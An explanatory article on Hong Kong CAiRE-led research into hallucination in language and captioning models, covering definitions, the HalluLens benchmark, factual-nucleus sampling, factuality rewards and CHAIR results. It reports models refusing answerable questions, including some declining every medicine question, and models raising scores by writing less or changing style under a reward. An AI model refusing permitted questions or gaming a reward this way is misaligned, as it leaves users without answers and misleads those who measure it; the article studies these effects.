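# HKUST CAiRE's research on reducing hallucination in language and vision-language models

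## What is hallucination, and what did the Hong Kong group set out to do about it?

In research on language models, hallucination means fluent output that is nonsensical or unsupported by the source the model was meant to rely on. A news summary may give a date that appears nowhere in the article, or a chatbot may describe a medicine that does not exist. These errors are hard to spot because the text reads as smoothly as correct text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence.

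The Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) published a widely cited survey of hallucination in 2022 and then worked on reducing it. Pascale Fung, an engineering professor at HKUST, led the group, and four of her co-authors on the survey led the later studies. Nayeon Lee worked with the chip maker NVIDIA on making open-ended text more factual (2022), Wenliang Dai worked on image captions that mention absent objects (2023), and Ziwei Ji worked on models that check their own medical answers (2023). Yejin Bang and Ji then built a benchmark, HalluLens, as interns at FAIR, a research laboratory of Meta (2025). Fung's personal page lists her as CAiRE's director from 2018 to 2024. She has since been a senior director of AI research at FAIR, and is now co-founder and chief research and innovation officer of AMI Labs, a company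 that develops models of the physical world from sensor data. She keeps her HKUST chair. It is unclear who runs CAiRE in late 2026. HKUST's department profile still listed Fung as director in February 2026, and no successor is listed on CAiRE's homepage, where the newest item in August 2026 was a symposium from November 2023.

### The survey's definition

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define hallucination as "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The word comes from psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no external cause. In computer vision, it was once a favourable term for software filling in missing detail in an image.

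The survey distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with established knowledge about the world. If a library's notice gives Friday's closing time as five o'clock and a model's summary gives six, the summary is unfaithful even if the library really closes at six. If a user asks for the capital of Australia without attaching a document and the model answers Sydney, the answer is factually wrong, though there is no document for it to contradict. The two properties can also conflict. If the notice itself has the wrong hour, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false, and correcting the hour without comment would make the summary unfaithful.

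Ji and colleagues distinguish two types of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and its summary gives 2021. Extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, a summary states that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the original article does not mention China. Such additions may well be true, and may even be useful background, but most researchers treat them with caution because readers cannot verify them from the source.

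Tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarisation and higher in open-ended conversation, where a reply also has to be engaging. The survey found no standard definition of hallucination for question answering, and noted that most work in that area treated world knowledge as the source. The lack of a definition was a minor problem in early 2022, but it became a major one once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document.

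### How a language model produces text, and how another model can check it

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the input and all the text produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. For an input $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step:

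$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before step $t$. Nothing in this loop compares the text with a source or with the world.

The decoding rule can affect whether a model's answer is correct. For example, a model completing "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and everything else 0.1 together, treating each city's name as one token for simplicity. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so it outputs Canberra every time. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, draws at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, that set is Canberra and Sydney, and after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, Sydney has a one in three chance of being chosen. With p at 0.5, the set contains only Canberra. Each chosen token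 becomes part of the input for the next step, so a sentence that has started with Sydney will probably continue with details that fit Sydney.

Greedy decoding avoids the randomness of sampling, but Ji and colleagues mention in their account of earlier work that training and decoding for the most likely text can produce bland output or repetitive loops. Randomness adds variety, at some risk to accuracy.

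The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next more probable. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of examples for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or captioning images. Either stage can encourage hallucination. If the summaries in a training set contain facts that their articles lack, the model learns to add information missing from the source. Ji and colleagues regard this kind of mismatch as the main data-related cause of hallucination.

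Checking output by hand is slow, so researchers often use an entailment model instead. Trained on labelled examples, the model estimates whether a reference text supports (entails) a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Given the library notice with its closing time of five o'clock, a good model should accept "the library shuts before six on Friday", reject "the library closes at six on Friday", and return neither verdict for "the library reopens on Monday". Some systems, such as AlignScore, give a single score for support instead. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares AlignScore with methods that have no reference text. Entailment models can make mistakes, and even a perfect one would mark a true claim as unsupported if the reference omitted it, because it checks claims only against that reference.

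### HalluLens and the choice of reference

Once models began answering questions from what they had learned in training, they often had no "provided source" in the earlier survey's sense. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) therefore widened the term to include errors about the world, dividing it into faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that it was a mistake to judge hallucination by factuality, because testing factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which people may dispute. They argue that hallucination should instead be judged against the information the model had access to. In their revised definitions, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data.

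Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023. A user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model names Tokyo, in 2021. By December 2024 the correct answer was Paris, so the reply is factually wrong, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data. Answering "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, would be an extrinsic hallucination. In another example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. Answering "Paris" would then be an intrinsic hallucination, even though the 2024 Games did take place there.

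One practical argument for this is that the two faults need different fixes. A model that declines to answer when it lacks information hallucinates less but gains no knowledge. Supplying current documents with the question can correct the Olympics answer.

Bang and colleagues present their scheme as a continuation of the survey's, but it draws the line between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently. The survey classed the sentence about Chinese vaccine trials as extrinsic in 2022 because the article did not mention them. The 2025 definition of intrinsic hallucination includes content that the input does not support, so the same sentence in a summary would now seem to be intrinsic. Anyone comparing "extrinsic" rates across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

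There is also a problem of measurement. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that developers of most advanced models train on it. The benchmark has three new tasks, all for extrinsic hallucination, and a program generates fresh test questions for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on a fixed set:

- **PreciseWikiQA** consists of 5,000 short factual questions written by a language model from Wikipedia pages, with equal numbers of pages from ten levels of difficulty.
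- **LongWiki** has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. One model breaks each response into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages.
- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about things that do not exist, such as an invented species or a Hong Kong bookstore by the name of Storyhouse. The right response is to decline.

Bang and colleagues ran thirteen models from 2024 on these tasks. On PreciseWikiQA every question has an answer in Wikipedia, so they count a refusal as a failure, but a separate one from a wrong answer. Their hallucination rate is the share of wrong or unverifiable answers among the questions that the model did attempt. Converting their percentages to outcomes per 100 questions makes the effect of refusals easier to see:

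| Model (2024) | Refused | Wrong | Correct | Hallucination rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 56.8 | 11.6 | 31.6 | 26.8% |
| Claude-3-sonnet | 56.7 | 24.4 | 19.0 | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 48.4% |

The small Llama model's rate in the last column is almost the same as GPT-4o's, but it answered only about one question in six and got fewer than nine in a hundred of all the questions right. The large Llama model has the lowest hallucination rate of all thirteen, partly because it declined more than half the questions. Claude-3-sonnet declined as many but gave about twice as many wrong answers, so refusing often does not guarantee a low rate. The rates are also based on different sets of questions, because the Llama and Claude models refused more often on obscure topics.

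NonExistentRefusal reverses the incentive because refusing is the correct response. On average, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct treated the invented thing as real in 6.9% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 42.3%. Models accepted names made by recombining real ones, as with species and medicines, far more often than the names of invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the first kind and 18.7% of the second. Two Llama models of the same size show the trade-off. Llama-3.3-70B refused far fewer of the answerable questions than Llama-3.1-70B (20% against 52%) but accepted more of the fictitious names (41% against 24%). Some refusals have nothing to do with knowledge. The Gemma models declined every question about an invented medicine because they declined questions about medicines in general.

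Models refused much less often on LongWiki, where the prompts avoid the most obscure topics, and the trade-off was between making accurate claims and making many of them. Wikipedia supported about 71% of GPT-4o's claims and 38% of Mistral-Nemo's. Because a model could raise that share by writing very little, Bang and colleagues also count supported claims against a quota of 32 and combine the two measures into one score. GPT-4o also had the highest combined score, 75.8 out of 100.

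Nearly every step in producing these figures relied on other models. In samples the researchers checked, 97.2% of the generated reference answers for PreciseWikiQA were correct, and 95.6% of the judging model's decisions about correctness were accurate. Errors of that size could reorder models with similar scores but could hardly produce the gaps in the table. The reliance on Wikipedia is a more serious limitation. Under the benchmark's definition, an answer is not a hallucination if anything in the training data supports it, but a model that repeats another website's error will still fail PreciseWikiQA. In practice, the task measures factuality on facts that the model has probably seen.

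Other researchers have adopted the scheme, but they still disagree about what "hallucination" should mean. Agnimo and colleagues used the distinction and the three tasks to test 46 measures of model uncertainty, and found that uncertainty was often only weakly related to hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the term for confident incorrect answers. They agree with Bang and colleagues that "I don't know" is not a hallucination. The two groups would disagree about the Tokyo example, because Kim and colleagues list a knowledge cutoff among the causes of confabulation, their name for a confident error that no rephrasing of the question corrects. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since whether a wrong answer matches the training data matters to a developer deciding how to fix it but has little importance for a user.

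The Hong Kong group's three main studies came before this revision, and they use "hallucination" and "factuality" for checks against different sources. Lee's study of open-ended text compares what a model writes with Wikipedia. Dai's captioning study compares the objects in a caption with the image's annotations, so it tests faithfulness to the input. Ji's medical study checks answers against medical references, so an answer can fail even if it agrees with everything in the model's training data.

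## Can a language model be made more factual without looking anything up?

A common way to make a model's text more factual is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval makes a system more complex and more expensive to run. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tried to improve factuality without it by changing only the rule that picks each token and how the model is trained. Their models had 126 million to 530 billion parameters and were only pre-trained, so they continued a text instead of answering a user.

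### FactualityPrompts

A model that continues a text can write about anything, so there is no obvious document to check it against. Lee and colleagues therefore prompted the model with short claims, each linked to a known Wikipedia article. They took 16,000 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Half are true, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath", and half are false, such as "Modern Family is solely a Dutch television sitcom". They included false claims because real users also make mistakes in their prompts.

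A filter removes sentences with nothing to check, meaning those that lack a named entity (a person, place, date and so on), use "I" or "we", or contain a question mark. Two metrics then compare the rest with Wikipedia:

- **Named-entity error** is the share of named entities in the continuations that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Lower is better.
- **Entailment ratio** is the share of continuations that an entailment model judges Wikipedia to support. A program first picks out the sentences in the article most similar to the continuation. A verdict of "neither supported nor contradicted" counts as a failure, so a low ratio does not mean that the rest is false.

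Both metrics can be wrong about a sentence. The 530-billion-parameter model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, when the author is Nicholas Sparks. The entity check should catch that mistake, because Forman isn't named in the film's article. It would miss the mistake if the model had credited the film's director, who is named there. A true remark that strays from the article's subject also raises the measured error.

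To validate the metrics, Lee and colleagues had people label 200 continuations as factual or not. The entailment ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with one author's labels, and the entity error had a correlation of −0.77 (negative because more errors mean less factual text). The correlations weakened to 0.47 and −0.46 when the labels came from a majority vote of that author and two crowd workers. The crowd workers may have labelled badly, since fact-checking is slow work. The author, who helped design the metrics, may also have labelled text by much the same criteria the metrics use. One expert's labels can't show which explanation is right, so I would trust the benchmark on large differences between methods and much less on small ones.

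### Larger models and less random decoding

The baseline results, for true prompts, show the effect of size and of the decoding rule:

| Parameters | Entity error, top-p 0.9 | Entity error, greedy | Entailment ratio, top-p 0.9 | Entailment ratio, greedy | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 59.1% |
| 357M | 56.7% | 43.0% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 45.2% |
| 1.3B | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
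| 8.3B | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| 530B | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 15.9% |

Larger models made fewer entity errors with both greedy decoding and top-p sampling. Greedy decoding made fewer than top-p sampling at every model size, but its text often ended in a repeating loop, which happened in less than 1% of top-p text. Greedy decoding also scored far lower on diversity, the proportion of distinct four-token sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt (0.08 against 0.90 at 530B). Part of that gap arises because greedy decoding produces the same text all ten times.

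False prompts raised the top-p entity error by 4 points in the 126M-parameter model and by 7 points in the 530B-parameter model, perhaps because larger models are better at imitating the prompt.

The finding that larger models are more factual seems to contradict results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which larger models had been less truthful. Lee and colleagues reply that the two tests cover different knowledge. TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, while FactualityPrompts mostly tests details such as names and dates. A model that reproduces its training text more closely will do better on a birth year that most websites get right but worse on a myth that many of them repeat.

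### Factual-nucleus sampling

Greedy decoding is too repetitive and top-p sampling too error-prone, so Lee and colleagues looked for a rule in between. They assumed that randomness does more damage late in a sentence than early on. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the model to nothing false, but the ending it chose, "a Lutheran minister", was an invention. Their rule, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the pool of candidate tokens as the sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

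$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the starting threshold, $\lambda$ is the decay factor and $\omega$ is a floor. After each full stop, $t$ goes back to 1.

With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, then 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.53. It reaches 0.31 at the eleventh token. The twelfth would get 0.28, which is below the floor, so the threshold stays at 0.3 until the sentence ends. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is" with one token per word. The city is the sixth token, so its threshold is 0.53. If Canberra has a probability of 0.6, as in the earlier example, it is the only candidate. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, Sydney had a one in three chance of being chosen.

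Tests on the 1.3B model with true prompts added the parts one at a time:

| Decoding rule | Entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| With decay (λ = 0.9) | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| With decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| With decay, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| With decay, reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
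| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

The decay accounts for the whole gain in factuality. Used alone, however, it lets the threshold fall towards zero over a long passage, so after a sentence or two the model is effectively decoding greedily and loops almost as often as it would with greedy decoding. The reset removes two-thirds of the looping. The floor removes a little more and adds some variety, but raises the error by 0.6 points. Raising the floor to 0.7 makes the text about as diverse as Wikipedia's (0.77) while keeping more than half of the factuality gain.

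Lowering p in top-p sampling also reduces errors, so it is fairer to compare factual-nucleus sampling with top-p sampling at lower values of p. Lee and colleagues tried values down to 0.3 and found that factual-nucleus sampling produced fewer entity errors at the same level of diversity.

### TopicPrefix and the sentence completion loss

A decoding rule can only work with the probabilities that the model supplies. The errors about Forman and Witwer's father both occurred under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness. They arose because the model had learned wrong associations between names that appear in similar contexts.

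Further training on reliable text does not necessarily make a model more factual. After the 1.3B model was trained further on plain Wikipedia, its entity error was 52.5%, compared with 52.4% before. Under factual-nucleus sampling, its entailment ratio fell from 10.1% to 7.1%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how the training text is split. Developers usually cut long documents into pieces to fit in memory, and a piece of Barack Obama's article may contain the sentence "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois" without any indication of who "he" is.

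TopicPrefix puts the article's title in front of every sentence, so that each sentence names the subject. Training on Wikipedia in this form cut the entity error to 34.4% with top-p sampling and to 27.6% with factual-nucleus sampling. But the entailment ratio, where higher is better, was 8.7% with factual-nucleus sampling, still below the original model's 10.1%. Some of the fall in entity error may therefore come from the model keeping to the article's subject, where the names it uses are more likely to match, rather than getting more facts right.

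The second change concerns what the model practises. Ordinary training penalises poor predictions equally at every position in a sentence. The sentence completion loss counts only the later ones:

$$L = -\sum_{t=k}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the length of the sentence and $k$ is a pivot. The model still reads the tokens before the pivot, but its predictions of those tokens do not affect training. Lee and colleagues tried placing the pivot at the midpoint, at a random position, and at the root of the sentence's grammatical structure. They recommend the midpoint because it worked about as well as the others.

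This loss made little difference by itself. In a smaller test with 3,000 prompts, the entity error was 56.2% with it and 55.9% without it. Combined with TopicPrefix and factual-nucleus sampling, it raised the entailment ratio from 8.7% to 17.4% and cut the entity error from 27.6% to 23.6%, but repetition rose from 8.0% to 14.4%. One plausible reason it didn't help alone is that training a model to complete a sentence about "he" is of little use if the model can't tell who "he" refers to.

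### How much of the gain came from training?

The paper's best-known result is a fall in entity error from 33.3% to 14.5% in the 530B model. These are the figures behind it, again for true prompts:

| 530B model | Entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, top-p 0.9 | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Untouched, greedy | 20.9% | 31.9% | 0.08 | 15.9% |
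| New training, top-p 0.9 | 18.3% | 19.3% | 0.68 | 0.1% |
| New training, factual-nucleus | 14.5% | 25.5% | 0.33 | 0.2% |

Training alone accounts for 15 of the 18.8 points. The new sampling rule accounts for the other 3.8 and halves the remaining diversity, from 0.68 to 0.33. This split depends partly on which method is counted first, because their effects overlap. On the 1.3B model, the sampling rule removed 10.3 points without the new training and 8.0 with it.

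The full method's advantage also depends on the baseline. Compared with greedy decoding, its advantage in entity error shrinks to about 6 points, and its entailment ratio is lower (25.5% against 31.9%). Greedy decoding may owe some of its score to restating the prompt. Given "San Francisco is the location of a bridge", the untouched model repeatedly wrote that the bridge is located in San Francisco, which Wikipedia supports but which adds nothing to the prompt. The full method almost eliminated such loops, an advantage that neither factuality metric measures.

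The treatment did not make the model resistant to false premises. The fully treated model continued the prompt about *Modern Family* by writing that the show had a Dutch premiere in 2007, then named its actual American creators. The entity error across all false prompts was 17.7%.

### Later tests of the sampling rule and the benchmark

Chatbots are a different test because developers fine-tune them to answer questions. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested factual-nucleus sampling on Llama 2-Chat 7B, using 1,000 questions from five fields and GPT-4 to judge the answers. The method beat both greedy decoding and top-p sampling only in science, where 41.0% of its answers contained a false statement, compared with about 49% for each of the others. It came between them in biomedicine, education and open-domain questions, and was worse than either in finance. Li and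 colleagues nevertheless describe it as doing well in three fields, though they warn that the results are sensitive to the settings. The results also weaken the method's premise that randomness makes text less factual, since greedy decoding, which isn't random, produced more false answers than top-p sampling in finance, education and the open domain.

Position in the sentence is a crude guide to the risk of error. A model may be unsure of a screenwriter's name because it lacks the fact, or unsure how to begin the next sentence because many beginnings would do. In both cases the probabilities are spread over many tokens, but only the first kind of uncertainty calls for caution. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model to distinguish the two. The small model estimates how uncertain an infinitely large model would be about the next token, and the method lowers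 the sampling threshold when the actual model is much more uncertain than that estimate. On FactualityPrompts, with the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia, this gave a better balance of factuality and diversity than top-p sampling. Factual-nucleus sampling also beat top-p, but only where diversity was low. Chang and colleagues add that factual-nucleus sampling's assumption about sentence endings may fail for other languages or for computer code.

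Human raters saw a smaller difference. They rated REAL sampling more factual than top-p in 26% of comparisons, less factual in 20.5%, and equally factual in the rest. The raters agreed only weakly with each other.

Chang and colleagues also point out that the benchmark's code checks only the first sentence after the prompt. They repeated their own tests on three sentences and found similar trends. In the 2022 results, this limitation matters most for the reset, which takes effect only from the second sentence. If Lee and colleagues scored their text with the same code, the nearly identical error rates with and without the reset are weak evidence of how much it reduces accuracy.

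Retrieval helped only a little on this benchmark. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, pre-trained a 1.5B model that retrieves similar passages from its training corpus as it generates text. With greedy decoding, the entity error fell from 39.9% to 37.4%, and with top-p sampling it hardly changed (52.4% to 52.1%). TopicPrefix had helped far more in a model of about the same size. The comparison is not quite fair, because TopicPrefix used Wikipedia, which also supplies the benchmark's answers, while the retrieval model used a general corpus.

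Other decoding methods use a second model. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) checks each short run of tokens against a larger model's probabilities and regenerates the suspicious ones. The check gives early tokens more weight because later text builds on them. This is in tension with the idea that randomness is safest at the start of a sentence, although that idea concerns position within a sentence, while *Monitoring Decoding* measures position across the whole response.

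### From Wikipedia sentences to rewards

The Hong Kong group also worked on giving models outside knowledge. In RHO (2023), Ji, Lee, Fung and others gave a dialogue model facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, and used the graph to re-rank candidate replies. RHO can use facts the model never learned, but only if the graph contains them. Lee's methods rely on what the model has learned and need no database when it generates text.

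Several studies from 2025 and 2026 combine the two approaches by looking things up during training only. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests that earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning models neglected factuality because it focused on math and coding, where answers are easier to check.

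Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a very simple score. For each training prompt they store relevant web pages in advance. A second model compares the whole answer with passages from those pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

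where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, for drifting away from the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The test is more lenient than the entailment ratio, because a claim that the pages do not mention still earns the reward.

This cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3% on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model. The number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, so the model was not just writing less. On short questions, it learned to answer "I don't know" more often. Chen and colleagues also tested a graded reward, based on the percentage of correct claims. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the graded reward reduced false claims by 29.1%, compared with 43.0% for the all-or-nothing reward. Chen and colleagues argue that partial credit lets a model raise its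 score by changing its style. The graded reward also lowered the 8B model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward for each sentence of a model's reasoning and a separate reward for the final answer. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it.

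All of these methods face a version of the trade-off that Lee and colleagues found between factuality and diversity. A model can avoid false claims by making very few claims, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that training on a factuality reward alone can have unintended results. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore rewards both the share of a response's claims that are true and the share of the relevant facts it includes. Its reward needs no live search because it uses a checklist prepared in advance and a trained model that scores truthfulness. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) also rewards coverage, using a question-specific list of the information a good answer should contain.

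## Why do captioning models mention objects that are not in the picture?

The usual explanation of object hallucination is that the model relies too much on word patterns and too little on the image (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026, *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*). An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a text decoder, which is a language model, writes each word of the caption from those vectors and the words before it. Suppose a caption has reached "a desk with a keyboard and a". Many training captions continue with "mouse", so that word is probable even if the desk has no mouse on it.

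In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022, which appeared at a conference in 2023), Dai, Liu and colleagues studied how the fine-tuning reward, the type of image encoder and the pre-training tasks affect a captioning model's tendency to mention objects that are not in the picture.

### Counting absent objects with CHAIR

The study's measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which other researchers introduced in 2018. A program finds the object words in each caption and checks them against the image's annotations. It reports two rates:

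$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Take an invented photo of a dog on a sofa, with nothing else in view, and three invented captions:

| Caption | Objects counted | Absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| A puppy lies on a sofa under a chandelier. | dog, couch | none |
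| A dog lies on a sofa next to a remote control. | dog, couch, remote | remote |
| A dog and a cat lie on a sofa in front of a television. | dog, cat, couch, TV | cat, TV |

Three of the nine counted objects are absent, so CHAIRi is 33%. Two of the three captions contain at least one absent object, so CHAIRs is 67%. A list of synonyms maps "puppy" to "dog" and "sofa" to "couch", so that these words aren't wrongly counted as hallucinations. The chandelier is also a hallucination, but it isn't counted because the list has no category for it.

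Dai and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on COCO, a Microsoft dataset of everyday photos with at least five human captions each. They used 5,000 other COCO images and the dataset's 80 object categories. To test the models on unfamiliar objects, they used NoCaps, whose images come from a collection with 600 object classes. They merged these into 139 broader classes. The NoCaps results below are for its "out-of-domain" images, which show objects that the COCO captions do not cover.

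### Better caption scores can hide more hallucination

Researchers usually score captions with metrics such as CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording resembles human captions of the same image. A caption can score well by matching most of the human phrases and still add an object that is not there. Developers often go further and use CIDEr as the reward in a second round of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. This is what that extra training did to two models:

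| Model | CIDEr, COCO | CHAIRs, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps | CHAIRs, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | 129.3 | 10.0% | 83.1 | 21.2% |
| VinVL Base, CIDEr reward | 140.4 | 10.9% | 87.5 | 32.1% |
| OFA Large | 140.5 | 8.9% | 103.2 | 10.2% |
| OFA Large, CIDEr reward | 149.5 | 8.1% | 113.1 | 12.4% |

After the extra training, VinVL Base's CIDEr score rose on both datasets, but the share of NoCaps captions that mentioned an absent object also rose, from about a fifth to almost a third. In one example, VinVL had correctly described a green waste container with a face painted on it, but after the training it described "a picture of a dog" on the container. Dai and colleagues suspect that the reward favours words that often resemble the human captions, even when the image does not support them.

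OFA Large hallucinated less on COCO after the extra training, which the researchers attribute to its stronger pre-training. But it hallucinated more on NoCaps, so the improvement was limited to familiar kinds of image. It is also uncertain how much the extra training increases hallucination. The increases on COCO in the other models tested were between 0.1 and 0.9 points, and the large increase comes from one model. Only VinVL Base and OFA Large have NoCaps results both with and without the reward.

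### Are patches better than regions and grids?

There are three common ways to turn an image into vectors:

- **Region encoders** run an object detector and produce a vector for each object or area it finds.
- **Grid encoders** use a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and produces a grid of features.
- **Patch encoders** cut the image into small squares and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes tokens.

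Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, notes that region encoders suit questions about individual objects but may miss the wider scene. Dai and colleagues attached eight encoders to the same text decoder and fine-tuned each combination on COCO, without first pre-training the two parts together:

| Encoder | Type | Parameters | CHAIRs, COCO | CHAIRs, NoCaps |
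|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD-RN101 | Region | 45M | 15.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNeXt-152 | Region | 60M | 12.9% | 41.1% |
| RN50×4 | Grid | 83M | 19.1% | 49.9% |
| RN50×16 | Grid | 160M | 15.8% | 45.2% |
| RN50×64 | Grid | 401M | 13.2% | 36.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | Patch | 84M | 17.9% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch | 82M | 14.7% | 42.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | Patch | 290M | 11.6% | 33.5% |

The clearest result is that smaller image patches reduced hallucination. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are nearly the same size, but halving the patch width from 32 pixels to 16 cut the hallucination rate on COCO from 17.9% to 14.7%. Smaller patches also give the decoder four times as many patches, so a small object is less likely to share one with its surroundings.

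The study concludes that patch encoders are best, and its comparison with grid encoders supports this. ViT-B/16, a patch encoder, did better than a grid encoder with almost twice as many parameters. Both came from CLIP, a family of models trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs.

The comparison with region encoders is much less convincing. ViT-L/14 has nearly five times as many parameters as ResNeXt-152, and ResNeXt-152 beat the more similarly sized ViT-B/16 on both datasets. All eight encoders did much worse on unfamiliar images, not just the region encoders, as Dai and colleagues argue. Hallucination rates rose by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, with ResNeXt-152 at the top of that narrow range. The region encoders were also trained differently, because their detectors had learned from labelled objects in COCO. The table therefore can't show whether patches are better than regions for a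 given size and training set.

### Which pre-training tasks help?

The next experiments started from the ViT-L/14 model and added joint pre-training on images and text. A contrastive loss trains the model to give similar vectors to an image and its caption, and dissimilar vectors to mismatched pairs. A matching loss trains it to decide whether an image and a sentence belong together. Caption generation trains it to write the caption. The training data came from Visual Genome, which has many short descriptions of parts of each image, or from CC3M, which has three million image-text pairs.

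| Pre-training | CHAIRs, COCO | CHAIRs, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 33.5% |
| Contrastive (CC3M) | 11.7% | 33.8% |
| Contrastive, comparing words with patches (CC3M) | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| The same, plus matching (CC3M) | 11.5% | 33.1% |
| Caption generation (Visual Genome) | 9.8% | 13.9% |
| Caption generation plus ObjMLM (Visual Genome) | 9.2% | 13.1% |
| Caption generation (CC3M) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
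| Caption generation plus ObjMLM (CC3M) | 9.0% | 13.1% |

The contrastive and matching losses barely changed hallucination rates, even when the matching task was made harder with wrong captions that resembled the right one. A model can often pick the right caption from the general scene without checking each object. Dai and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss mainly improves this general understanding. The version of that loss that compares individual words with individual image patches did slightly better.

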